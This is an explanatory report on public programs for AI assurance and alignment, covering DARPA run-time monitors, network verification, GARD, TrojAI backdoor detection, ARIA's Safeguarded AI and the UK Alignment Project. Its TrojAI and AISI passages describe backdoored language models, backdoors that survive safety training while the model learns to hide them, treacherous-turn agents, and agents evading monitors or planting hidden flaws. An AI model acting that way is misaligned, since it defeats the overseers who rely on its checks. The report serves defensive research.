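Software for civil aircraft normally has to meet the DO-178C standard. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains that developers must show that the software does what its requirements state and nothing else. They write tests for each requirement, then look for code that the tests never ran, which may be there by mistake and could do something unexpected in flight.

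Engineers learn almost nothing from this check about a learning-enabled component, a system part whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of hand-written rules. Suppose a neural network finds the centreline of a taxiway in camera images. A single image can run every line of the network's code, but the network's behaviour comes from learned numbers that nobody can trace to a requirement. Certification also assumes that engineers can completely specify and verify correct behaviour before the system operates, according to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, where the program's researchers shared their work.

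Testing alone would take too long. In *Assured Autonomy*, a set of slides for prospective applicants, DARPA manager Neema (2017) cited a RAND Corporation estimate that the necessary road testing could take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion.

### A monitor and a simple fallback

Neema's plan started from the assurance case, the same kind of argument as the safety cases that driverless car companies later used. For a learned component, much of the evidence in such a case holds only under certain conditions. Simulations in morning light, for example, might show that the network finds the centreline reliably only in that light. The program therefore added monitors that check such conditions while the vehicle is operating, and a simpler way to keep it safe when they no longer hold.

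Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace, an aircraft electronics company, demonstrated this on a taxiing aircraft. They deliberately trained the network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. One monitor tracked the aircraft's distance from the centreline by GPS. Another found the painted line with conventional image processing, and a third used motion sensors when the other two were unavailable. If the best available estimate showed that the aircraft was straying too far, or soon would, the software ordered it to slow down or stop. Slowing shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to recover, which avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway.

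The team used a formal specification to generate the software that chose between monitors and issued these orders, along with a proof that the software was correct. They did not have to prove anything about the network. Cofer pointed out that the approach only helps if the monitors and the fallback are easier to verify than the network. That is true of a taxiing aircraft, which can usually stop, but an aircraft in the air can't.

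A further monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the training data. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, developed a test for this with DARPA funding, based on a statistical method called conformal prediction. To apply it to the taxiing aircraft, engineers would first set aside some images taken in the training conditions, say 1,000, as a calibration set. A second network would give each image a strangeness score, for example by compressing the image, rebuilding it and measuring the error. Because this network has only learned to rebuild familiar scenes, it does badly on unfamiliar ones. The monitor scores each new image in the same way and calculates

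p = calibration images at least as strange as the new one / all calibration images

If only 3 of the 1,000 calibration images are at least as strange as a new image taken in heavy rain, p is 0.003, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.01 flags the new image. At this threshold, the monitor flags only about 1 percent of images from the training conditions, regardless of how the engineers measure strangeness.

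Even a 1 percent false alarm rate is too high for a camera that takes 20 images a second, since it would cause a false alarm every five seconds on average. The researchers therefore combined the results from many images. In one version, each image multiplies a running score by 0.5/√p, and the alarm goes off when the score passes a limit. An ordinary p of 0.5 reduces the score by about 30 percent, but a p of 0.01 multiplies it by five, so three such images in a row raise it 125-fold.

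Cai and Koutsoukos tested their monitor on a simulated car approaching an obstacle about 100 metres ahead at 90 to 100 kilometres per hour. A network estimated the distance from camera images. It had been trained only on dry weather and light rain, and in heavier rain it could misjudge the distance badly enough for the car to crash. The monitor raised very few false alarms and detected the change in less than a second, though a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels about 28 metres in that time.

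The 1 percent limit applies to false alarms, not to missed dangers. A network can also be right about an unfamiliar image or wrong about a familiar one. The statistics also assume that the order of the images doesn't matter, which is only roughly true of video. Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues acknowledge this in *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* and apply the test to short stretches of video, where the assumption is more reasonable.

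### Trials on land, in the air and underwater

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes tests of the methods on real vehicles after the first 18 months. A small Boeing test aircraft detected an obstacle while taxiing and went around it, and it stopped when something obscured its camera. An Army off-road vehicle followed a planned path around obstacles, using laser data that a partly verified system had sorted into "ground" and "not ground". An underwater vehicle from Northrop Grumman inspected equipment on the seafloor without a map. Karsai and colleagues added a monitor to the underwater vehicle's software to detect when the vehicle lost sight of the pipe it was following.

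DARPA published few numbers. Neema's slides had suggested reducing the number of physical trials needed for assurance, which was then 10,000 to 100,000, by a factor of 1,000, and limiting the monitors to 10 percent of the system's resources. DARPA didn't report progress on either target in its account of the first phase. It did report that the underwater vehicle needed significantly less time and energy for its mission, but that is a gain in capability rather than in assurance.

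Researchers used VerifAI, a toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, to search a flight simulator for conditions in which TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental neural network for taxiing aircraft, failed. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that the aircraft met its specification 55 percent of the time at first and 86 percent after one round of retraining. The researchers called the remaining 14 percent failure rate "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system.

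### Proofs about neural networks

Proofs about the networks themselves could supply some of the evidence for an assurance case. Suppose a tiny network takes an input x between 0 and 1 and has two neurons:

a = max(0, 2x − 1)
b = max(0, 1 − 2x)

In a simple example, a neural network adds the outputs of two neurons, a and b, to produce a steering command, and engineers want to prove that the command never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron can reach 1, so a quick estimate gives a maximum of 2, which is too high to prove the limit. But the two neurons are never active together. If the verifier splits the range of the input x at 0.5, a is 0 in the lower half and b is 0 in the upper half, so the command never exceeds 1. The best verifiers combine quick estimates with such splits. Each extra split can double the number of cases, so large networks are hard to verify.

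Genin, Papusha and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* that researchers have proved about 50 safety-related properties of networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. One is that the network gives no alert if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Proof tools can also find faults. Cofer (2023) describes a check of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The check confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from a dangerously close one flying in the same direction, but found that it failed to turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

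Since 2020 researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, which *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* counts among the results of DARPA's program. A verifier earns 10 points for proving a property or finding a valid counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Eight teams entered in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and eleven in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give these results for the top four tools in the main track:

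| Tool | Score | Problems solved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |

Vibecheck's developers had AI write its code, and it nearly beat a tool based on years of research. AI may therefore make verifiers much cheaper to build. But verifiers can be wrong too, as NeuralSAT's 94 errors show. The organisers want every claimed proof to eventually come in a form that another program can check.

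The problems remain small by the standards of modern AI. One 2026 benchmark draws on six networks that label small photos. Before the competition, its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about whether slight changes to a photo could alter its label, allowing up to 1,000 seconds for each. The tool failed to settle 5 percent of the questions overall, and 14 percent for one network.

### GARD and deceptive inputs

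When DARPA launched *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)* in 2019, researchers already knew that small changes to an image could mislead a neural network. DARPA gave the example of an altered stop sign that a person would still recognise but a car's software read as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit. Most defences protected against specific attacks their designers had in mind, so DARPA used the GARD solicitation to ask for theory and better testing methods as well as new defences.

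GARD's main testing tool was Armory, shared software that runs a defence against a range of attacks in repeatable scenarios. Researchers can change the scenarios to see whether a defence still works under conditions its designers did not expect. According to DARPA, Armory drew on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an existing software library that GARD's researchers expanded.

Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" (DefenseScoop, *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, 2024). But DARPA does not appear to have published a final report or overall scores for the program, so outsiders can't easily check how much its defences improved on earlier ones.

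The verification competition gives a rough idea of how much accuracy networks still lose when they have to resist larger changes to an image. One network in the 2026 benchmark was trained to resist changes of up to 8 steps, on a scale of 255, in the brightness of each pixel's colours. It labelled 57 percent of the original photos correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove that it would stay correct under all such changes for only 35 percent. For a separate network that only had to resist changes of up to 2 steps, the figures were 84 and 66 percent.

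### TrojAI and hidden backdoors

A model with a backdoor, or trojan, behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, so they can miss the backdoor. IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019 to develop tools that could inspect a finished model, because many organisations use models from outside suppliers without seeing how they were trained. In 2022 it extended the program to removing backdoors as well as finding them.

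Judging by GARD's published record, TrojAI's evaluation was much stricter. NIST and its partners created 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, for tasks that included labelling images, analysing text, playing simple games and detecting malware. Teams developed detectors using some of the models and submitted the detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran offline on hidden models. This kept people from inspecting the hidden models by hand, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Researchers outside the program could also enter.

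The main measure of detection, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Teams mostly used two methods. Weight analysis, which looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's learned parameters, is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. It takes more computing power but was arguably the most successful method.

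One backdoor-detection method scored 0.99 on small malware detectors, and four teams scored a perfect 1.0 in a 2024 test on language models, although the hidden set had only 12 models. Those perfect scores were a poor guide to performance on other backdoors. When the evaluators tried the same methods on models whose backdoors worked less reliably, some did little better than guessing. In an earlier test on question-answering models, the same kind of change typically lowered the score by less than 0.05.

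Detectors also needed a lot of adjustment for each new type of model, and they raised false alarms when clean models had learned misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. These shortcuts can also be dangerous, so some of the false alarms were useful.

To score the removal of backdoors, the program used a measure called Fidelity:

Fidelity = (share of the backdoor's success removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

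If a repair cuts a backdoor's success rate from 90 to 9 percent, it removes 90 percent of that success rate. If the model's accuracy also falls from 80 to 76 percent, the model keeps 95 percent of its original accuracy, and Fidelity is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Reese and colleagues consider several repair methods promising but conclude that none can guarantee a clean model.

The evaluators also looked for harmful behaviour that nobody had planted. They trained game-playing agents in settings that rewarded a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well until circumstances change and then acts harmfully. No agent developed this behaviour on its own, although the evaluators could easily train an agent to show it. The settings were simple, so this is weak evidence about more capable systems.

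### What regulators, the military and companies adopted

Run-time monitoring has advanced most in aviation, but the idea predates Assured Autonomy. The standards body ASTM published a standard in 2017 for monitors that limit the behaviour of complex software on drones, and Cofer's team built on it. They hoped the Federal Aviation Administration would let manufacturers update learned software without recertifying the whole aircraft if such a monitor was in place. NASA has since tested similar safeguards on small drones, with monitors that run independently of an unverified autopilot (Ancel, 2024). These tests show interest in the method, but it is hard to credit DARPA with that interest. No aviation regulator appears to have relied on Assured Autonomy's tools to certify a learned component for a critical role.

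GARD produced the clearest transition to military use. DARPA gave some of the program's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which was supposed to help the armed services adapt them. DARPA also released open-source versions, and some of the algorithms came from work with Google researchers. In 2022 the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) published short descriptions of both DARPA programs, *Assured Autonomy* and *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception*. The descriptions state the programs' goals but do not require anyone to use the tools.

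One obstacle is that military buyers don't know where such tools fit. In *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) credit Assured Autonomy with advances in formal methods and monitoring, but argue that the remaining gaps will stay unclear until researchers work out how these methods fit into the usual process of designing, buying and maintaining a system. Verified software had a similar problem decades earlier, when agencies paid for the research but didn't consistently demand the products.

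Companies took part in all this work, and two of them, Safe Intelligence and MathWorks, paid the computing costs of the 2026 verification competition. TrojAI produced public datasets that researchers around the world have used, although IARPA had hoped for more outside participation. TrojAI probably influenced its field more than Assured Autonomy influenced its own, because research on backdoors was still new when TrojAI began.

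### From small networks to large language models

Verification is hardest for language models. The taxiing network has one job, and engineers can measure its performance in metres, but nobody can precisely specify what counts as a helpful and harmless answer to any question. Language models' size is also a problem. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) reports successes on networks with up to a million neurons, mostly in checking whether small changes to an image affect its label. Leading language models are vastly larger, and even the best verifier sometimes fails on the small image networks of 2026.

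Researchers have still made some progress. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes methods that extend such proofs to transformers, the type of network behind language models. Ladner and colleagues cite work from 2026 on verifying GPT models. These methods may eventually prove narrow properties, for example that replacing a word with a synonym won't change how a model classifies a message. That would be useful for a spam filter but would not show that a model's goals are safe.

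Reese and colleagues are pessimistic about backdoors. They call large language models a "security crisis" because the models have far too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a fixed phrase. They also review work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who found in 2024 that backdoors could survive safety training. In some cases, training meant to remove the bad behaviour taught the model to hide it better.

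Some of TrojAI's own results are more encouraging. The evaluators used linear probes, simple formulas fitted to a model's internal activity, to recognise when a backdoor was active in a language model. Across the backdoors, the best probe's score averaged 0.935, with a median of 0.993. However, the evaluators knew the triggers and could train the probes on examples, which a defender usually can't do. The average also ranged from 0.865 to 0.998 depending on how they planted the backdoor. Probes may be better at detecting known kinds of bad behaviour than at discovering unknown ones.

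Many language models are modified copies of a public model, so defenders can also compare the copy with the original and examine what changed. TrojAI's evaluators found that this comparison made backdoors much easier to detect, though it doesn't help if the original already has one.

Pairing a monitor with a simple fallback probably carries over best, at least for AI agents that act through other software. If an agent pays a company's bills, an ordinary program can block any payment above $500 and send it to a person for review. Engineers could verify that program without understanding the model. But this approach runs into Cofer's problem when the harm is hard to define. A monitor that has to recognise manipulative advice may need to be another language model, with many of the same weaknesses.

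### Starting after the capability

All three programs began after the systems they were meant to protect had become capable enough to use. DARPA announced Assured Autonomy ten years after driverless cars drove through a mock town in its Urban Challenge. TrojAI first tested large language models in 2024, nearly four years after OpenAI released GPT-3.

A good defence of this order is that researchers need a system to study before they can work on its assurance. Cofer's team needed a taxiing network before they could find out how it failed and which monitors would catch the failures. TrojAI's researchers also needed access to models, and they could begin work on large language models only after Meta released the weights of its Llama models in 2023. If IARPA had paid for backdoor detection in 2005, the researchers would have studied models that hardly anyone uses today.

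The defence is weaker for run-time monitors, because engineers can design a rule that keeps a vehicle inside a safe area before they know what kind of software will drive it. DARPA could have funded that work alongside its driverless-vehicle races. TrojAI also benefited from starting before large language models were widespread. When Llama appeared, NIST had been testing detectors for about three years and could add language models to a working system.

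## British public funding for AI alignment

The American assurance programs began after the systems they were meant to protect were in use. Britain has tried to start earlier by funding research on AI systems more capable than today's. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) opened its Safeguarded AI program in 2024 to show that powerful AI could work under mathematical guarantees. In 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, launched the Alignment Project, a fund explicitly for alignment research.

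### A world model, a specification and a verifier

ARIA gave Safeguarded AI £59 million. David Dalrymple, the program's first director, built its plan around three components. The first, a world model, is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect the outside world. The second, a safety specification, states which effects are acceptable. The third, a verifier, checks a proof that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. ARIA hoped to use these to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It wanted guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

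Such a guarantee is a number, usually a limit on the probability of harm. Suppose a grid operator has an AI system plan which power stations to run tomorrow, and the specification allows at most a 0.2 percent chance of a blackout. The plan depends on one transmission line. If the line fails, the world model gives a 10 percent chance of a blackout, and if it holds there is no risk. With q as the probability that the line fails,

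chance of a blackout = q × 0.10

If good records show that q is 2 percent, the result is exactly 0.2 percent and the plan passes. But if a rare kind of storm might be coming, the engineers may only be able to say that q is between 1 and 3 percent. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, meaning that nobody knows the probabilities well enough to average over them. The verifier then has to assume the worst value, 3 percent, which gives a result of 0.3 percent, and the gatekeeper rejects the plan. The AI system could propose keeping a gas plant on standby, which halves the risk of a blackout after a failure. This lowers the worst case to 0.15 percent, so the gatekeeper approves the new plan.

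A real grid has far too many possible states to work through like this. *Safeguarded AI*, a revised thesis from May 2026 by the program's current director, Nora Ammann, therefore relies heavily on certificates. A certificate is a compact mathematical object that guarantees a property and is much easier to check than to find. The classic example is a Lyapunov function. Suppose x is the distance of the grid's frequency from its target of 50 hertz, and a controller halves x every second. Take V = x² as the Lyapunov function. After one second V has fallen to (x/2)², a quarter of its old value, and it keeps shrinking at that rate, so the frequency must settle at the target. If the controller is a neural network, writing V by hand is infeasible, but engineers can train a second network to serve as V. A small, trusted checker then has to confirm that V falls from every starting state.

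The approach is attractive because nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote the plan or found the certificate. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an entry in a survey of safety research, notes that this avoids one of alignment's hard problems, getting a model to reveal what it really knows. The entry adds that the approach still requires a solution to "ontology", the choice of concepts in which the model describes the world.

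Critics think this is where it will fail. The 0.15 percent figure applies only to the model. If the engineers left out a cyberattack that disables the line and the gas plant together, the real risk could be many times higher even though the proof was valid. Nobody has defined manipulation or harm to a society as clearly as a blackout can be defined, and a very capable system might find a plan that satisfies the definition it was given but causes damage the definition doesn't cover.

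Supporters answer that the model can include wide ranges of uncertainty, as with the storm. They add that software can compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand over to a backup controller when the two diverge, much as DARPA's Assured Autonomy researchers did with their taxiing aircraft. These answers are good for power grids, where engineers already have tested models and know what they want to prevent. They help much less with a general-purpose assistant that gives people advice, because its world model would have to include those people.

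### What ARIA changed

ARIA has since cancelled the program's machine learning part, in which researchers would have used advanced AI to help experts build models and to train verifiable autonomous systems. It moved the £18 million set aside for this work, almost a third of the budget, to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann attributes the change to commercial AI progressing faster than ARIA had expected in early 2024. The decision fits ARIA's rule that it should fund only work that is unlikely to happen without it, since companies were already improving general-purpose models with far more money.

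ARIA also changed the goal. It had hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. By 2026 it thought a timely international agreement had become less likely, so it turned to "societal resilience", which means making software and infrastructure harder to attack or break. This is still work on safeguards, but most of it would protect society from AI-enabled attacks without making any AI system better aligned.

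The tooling part now has four strands. One group is developing a common mathematical language for models that mix software, physics and chance. Another is building a database in which many AI agents can store and check proofs in parallel. A third is working on ways for people to write and audit specifications, and a fourth studies who should decide which risks are acceptable and how a regulator could trust someone else's proof. The applications part begins with cybersecurity, and ARIA may extend it to energy, transport and medical devices.

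The program runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge. By May 2026 ARIA had committed all the tooling money but still had some to allocate for applications. Ammann would judge success by the "credible proof points" that these applications are supposed to supply. The thesis cites DARPA's helicopter as evidence that verified software can survive attack on a real vehicle. Its reading list includes newer theoretical work, such as an April 2026 paper by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers on combining Lyapunov functions, which could let engineers verify a large system piece by piece.

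### Whether AI has made proof affordable

The seL4 team needed about 20 person-years to prove 8,700 lines of code correct, and for decades this amount of labor was the main practical objection to formal verification. AI could now remove much of that labor. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes AI that solves competition math problems with proofs a computer can check. Ammann, who lists the paper among the work behind the program, points out that the effort of proof has always scaled poorly with system size, and expects AI tools to change that.

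Mathematics is a favourable case, though. An olympiad problem takes a few sentences to state, and mathematicians agree on what it means. The specification of seL4 is 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the code. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would take an engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. At seL4's ratio, a full specification of that toolkit would be about 9,000 lines, and a person would have to read all of them to know what the proof established. Proofs of narrower properties, such as the absence of memory errors, require far less reading but guarantee less.

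Ammann accepts this point, saying that as proofs get easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people have to audit those. A mistake in the specification is more likely to go unnoticed if the same AI system writes the code, the specification and the proof. One of the program's tools is therefore meant to show reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions before they approve a specification.

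Cheaper proofs may help most with maintenance. Changes to seL4 could take far longer to re-verify than to write, which would discourage most companies from verifying software that they update every week. If AI agents can repair the proof after each update, and the specification has barely changed, people have little new to read. So AI could largely solve the problem of cost for software with a stable specification. But cost was never the main obstacle to verifying a network that has to recognise cyclists.

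### The Alignment Project

AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two challenges that its fund poses to researchers. The first is to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even when they attempt to. The second is to design systems that don't attempt such actions. For an AI agent that maintains a company's servers, researchers working on the first challenge assume that the agent may try to plant a hidden flaw, and design permissions and monitors to stop it. Those working on the second try to train an agent that wouldn't try to plant one. Monitors are the more practical option today, but they become less reliable as the agent gets better at evading them.

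The UK government's call for proposals, *The Alignment Project*, invited people who had never considered the subject, because AISI wanted expertise from many fields. Debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving (later AISI's chief scientist) and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2018, shows why a theorist might be useful. Suppose an AI system states the total of a ledger with 1,024 entries, and a second system disputes it. The first must split the ledger in half and give a subtotal for each half. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong too, and the second system picks that half to split next. After ten splits a single entry is left, which a person can check. Most real questions don't divide so neatly, and a dishonest system may hide its error in an argument so large that its opponent can't find it. Working out when such a scheme can succeed is a problem in complexity theory, a field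 where few researchers had worked on AI safety.

The fund opened in July 2025 with over £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* also lists computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic, along with venture capital for companies with commercial alignment products. Computing matters because an academic group may have a good idea for testing large models but no means of running them.

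The UK government named two Canadian organisations as partners from the start, the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which runs CAISI's research program. CAISI is unrelated to the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has the same abbreviation. Australia's AI safety institute and Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropic funder, also joined the coalition.

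*UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the fund received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. In February 2026 AISI announced the first 60 grants and £12 million in new funding, which brought the total to £27 million. About one applicant in thirteen succeeded, and the average works out at £450,000 per project. The projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. One supports "Scientist AI", a design from the Canadian non-profit LawZero for a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, was also one of the fund's advisers at its launch. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, so clear rules on who may judge whom are more important.

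The grants were less than ten months old in December 2026, so the number of applicants is a better guide to the fund's effect so far than any research results. That number suggests that the field had lacked funding more than it had lacked interested researchers, although some applicants will have relabelled existing work to fit the call, as some American program managers did after the Mansfield Amendment.

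Continuity of funding also matters, because a mathematician who changes subject for a two-year grant needs some prospect of another, and a university will hesitate to create a permanent post in a field without steady funding. The 60 grants were the fund's first round, and AISI expected to reopen applications in the summer of 2026.

### The October 2026 package

Britain announced much larger sums for AI in the October 2026 Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives the amounts for security. The government did not publish a total, but the named items add up to £621 million, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026).

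| Purpose | Amount | Share of the £621 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biosecurity | £165 million | 27% |
| Cyber defence | £130 million | 21% |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | 19% |
| Investment in companies, procurement, chip design, local partnerships and other items | £206 million | 33% |
| Alignment research | No separate amount | |

By Budget day, four days later, the total had grown to more than £700 million, as Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported.

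Two-thirds of the £621 million counts as security spending, but most of that pays for using AI to defend against other threats. The biosecurity money includes £100 million for a laboratory that will apply AI to detecting biological threats, and £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures. The cyber money covers a National Cyber Shield, in which AI agents will help defend networks, and a £70 million centre that will search critical infrastructure for weaknesses. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) quotes a minister's warning against relying entirely on technology built overseas. This spending is sensible and would be useful against a misaligned system that attacked a network, but it doesn't make such a system less likely.

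Alignment research could get a share of AISI's £120 million, which HM Treasury assigns to testing, research and technical standards. Spending a quarter of that on alignment would provide £30 million, slightly more than the first round of the Alignment Project and about 5 percent of the package. The Treasury's announcement would also allow the Institute to spend much less.

### Nvidia's computing and Resolution's grant

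Ten days before the Treasury's announcement, the chipmaker Nvidia pledged $250 million worth of computing over five years for AI safety research in Britain. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) describes $50 million a year for academic laboratories working on the safety of AI agents. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that capabilities and safety must improve together, as trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026) reported.

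The pledge is harder to value than a grant, and it can't pay salaries. It consists of capacity from British cloud companies, and Nvidia had not settled which companies or on what terms, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). The research involves BOLD at Oxford, SOFAIR at University College London, and Imperial College. BOLD and SOFAIR appear to be the two laboratories that UKRI, the umbrella body for Britain's research councils, had launched in June with £60 million. Their stated aims were open-source AI that runs on ordinary hardware and AI that learns without huge data centres. Those are capability goals, so whether Nvidia's computing adds much to safety depends on which experiments these groups run.

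Philanthropy made the larger commitment to alignment. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit founded in June 2026. In Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the grant into a base of $108 million and $52 million that depends on successful hiring and on how much computing the group needs. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution, the full grant is more than four times the Alignment Project's £27 million and about equal to all the new money for AISI, which also has to cover testing and standards.

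Resolution's founders came largely from the government. It describes them as researchers from AISI's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project, and from Timaeus, a non-profit that studies how a network's abilities develop during training. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with an interview podcast, now introduces Irving as Resolution's cofounder and chief scientist. The group wants 40 to 80 staff within two years and plans to automate much of its research. Its founders think focusing on theory makes this automation safer, because an AI system can produce endless plausible experiments but a proof can be checked. As with ARIA's grid, the theorem still has to describe the systems that companies actually train.

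AISI lost people who knew its grantees well, but they still work in the field, now with several times the money and a small budget for funding others. Public funding let this team work together and gave them a reason to survey 800 proposals, so it probably contributed to Resolution. However, Irving had already worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a philanthropist might well have backed him without AISI.

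### Company money and independence

OpenAI contributed about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million. AISI tests OpenAI's models, and the grantees may study them. Microsoft, AWS and Anthropic also support the fund. The public contribution is therefore smaller than the £27 million that ministers announced in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

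In response to concerns about influence, OpenAI says its money does not affect which projects win. Particle News' *OpenAI and Microsoft back UK Alignment Project* reports that AISI oversees selection and Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, administers the grants, so OpenAI's contribution only increases the number of vetted teams the fund can support. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and says the company wants to support ideas that researchers can pursue outside the leading laboratories.

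This is a reasonable answer on selection, since AISI had published its two challenges before OpenAI joined. A theorist working on debate also needs nothing from OpenAI to reach a conclusion the company dislikes. The answer is weaker for experiments on the most advanced models, because the companies control access and can withdraw it. Computing credits create a similar dependence, and Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported questions about whether Britain was giving up some digital sovereignty. Quinn's *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI* questioned whether safety funding on this scale can keep up with the industry, and refusing company money would leave it further behind.

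The new biosecurity laboratory depends far more on companies. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) advertises up to £300 million, of which up to £200 million consists of model credits, access and technical help from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies set the price of their own credits, so the figure is a poor measure of how much they are giving. The government will also use part of AISI's £120 million to test these two companies' new models. No evidence has emerged that the companies' support has made any test more lenient, but a critical finding could now put two-thirds of the biosecurity laboratory's resources at risk.

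## American public funding for AI safety since 2023

The United States has funded work related to AI alignment through two programs, though it does not appear to have a dedicated public alignment fund like Britain's. In 2023, NSF started Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which was concerned about the risks of advanced AI. In 2026, DARPA and NSF launched AI Forge to work on some of the same technical problems for national security.

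### A guarantee for the whole system

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the solicitation for the earlier program, set proposal deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. NSF wanted researchers to state "end-to-end safety guarantees" clearly and precisely. Anyone who claimed to meet one had to provide rigorous evidence through analysis backed by experiments, a mathematical proof or both.

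An end-to-end guarantee covers everything from the sensors to the final action. Suppose a delivery robot uses a neural network to estimate its distance from a pedestrian, and a conventional controller to brake. Researchers might show that the estimate is wrong by more than 2 metres in at most 0.1 percent of encounters. They might also show that when the estimate is better than that, the controller brakes too late in at most 0.05 percent. Even if every bad estimate led to a collision,

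chance of a collision ≤ 0.1% + 0.05% = 0.15%

Neither testing the network alone nor a proof about the controller would give this result. But the limit may no longer hold if the robot moves to a snowy city or its network keeps learning from new images. Michael Littman, an NSF official, told Federal News Network that the program was looking for software that "remains safe even as it continues to adapt".

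NSF added that some projects might have to reverse-engineer a trained model, because testing it from the outside could miss unexpected behaviour. This allowed for interpretability work in a program that otherwise resembled DARPA's Assured Autonomy.

### Eleven projects

NSF planned to spend $20 million, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts and grants. Open Philanthropy contributed a quarter of that, $5 million, from its budget for potential risks from advanced AI. The arrangement let Open Philanthropy use NSF's reviewers and reach computer science departments through the agency.

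In its first year the program awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects. NSF divided them into "foundation" and "synergy" projects, and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Laboratory, a robotics group, won one of each. For the foundation project, Nikolai Matni and George Pappas proposed a feedback loop between a system's design before deployment and its adaptation afterwards. For example, if a drone meets stronger winds than its designers assumed, it could adjust in flight, and the designers could use its data to revise their assumptions.

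Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* describes a project on evaluating whole systems, such as autonomous vehicles and factory robots. A qualitative assessment might establish whether a vehicle can ever leave its lane, and a quantitative one might establish how likely that is.

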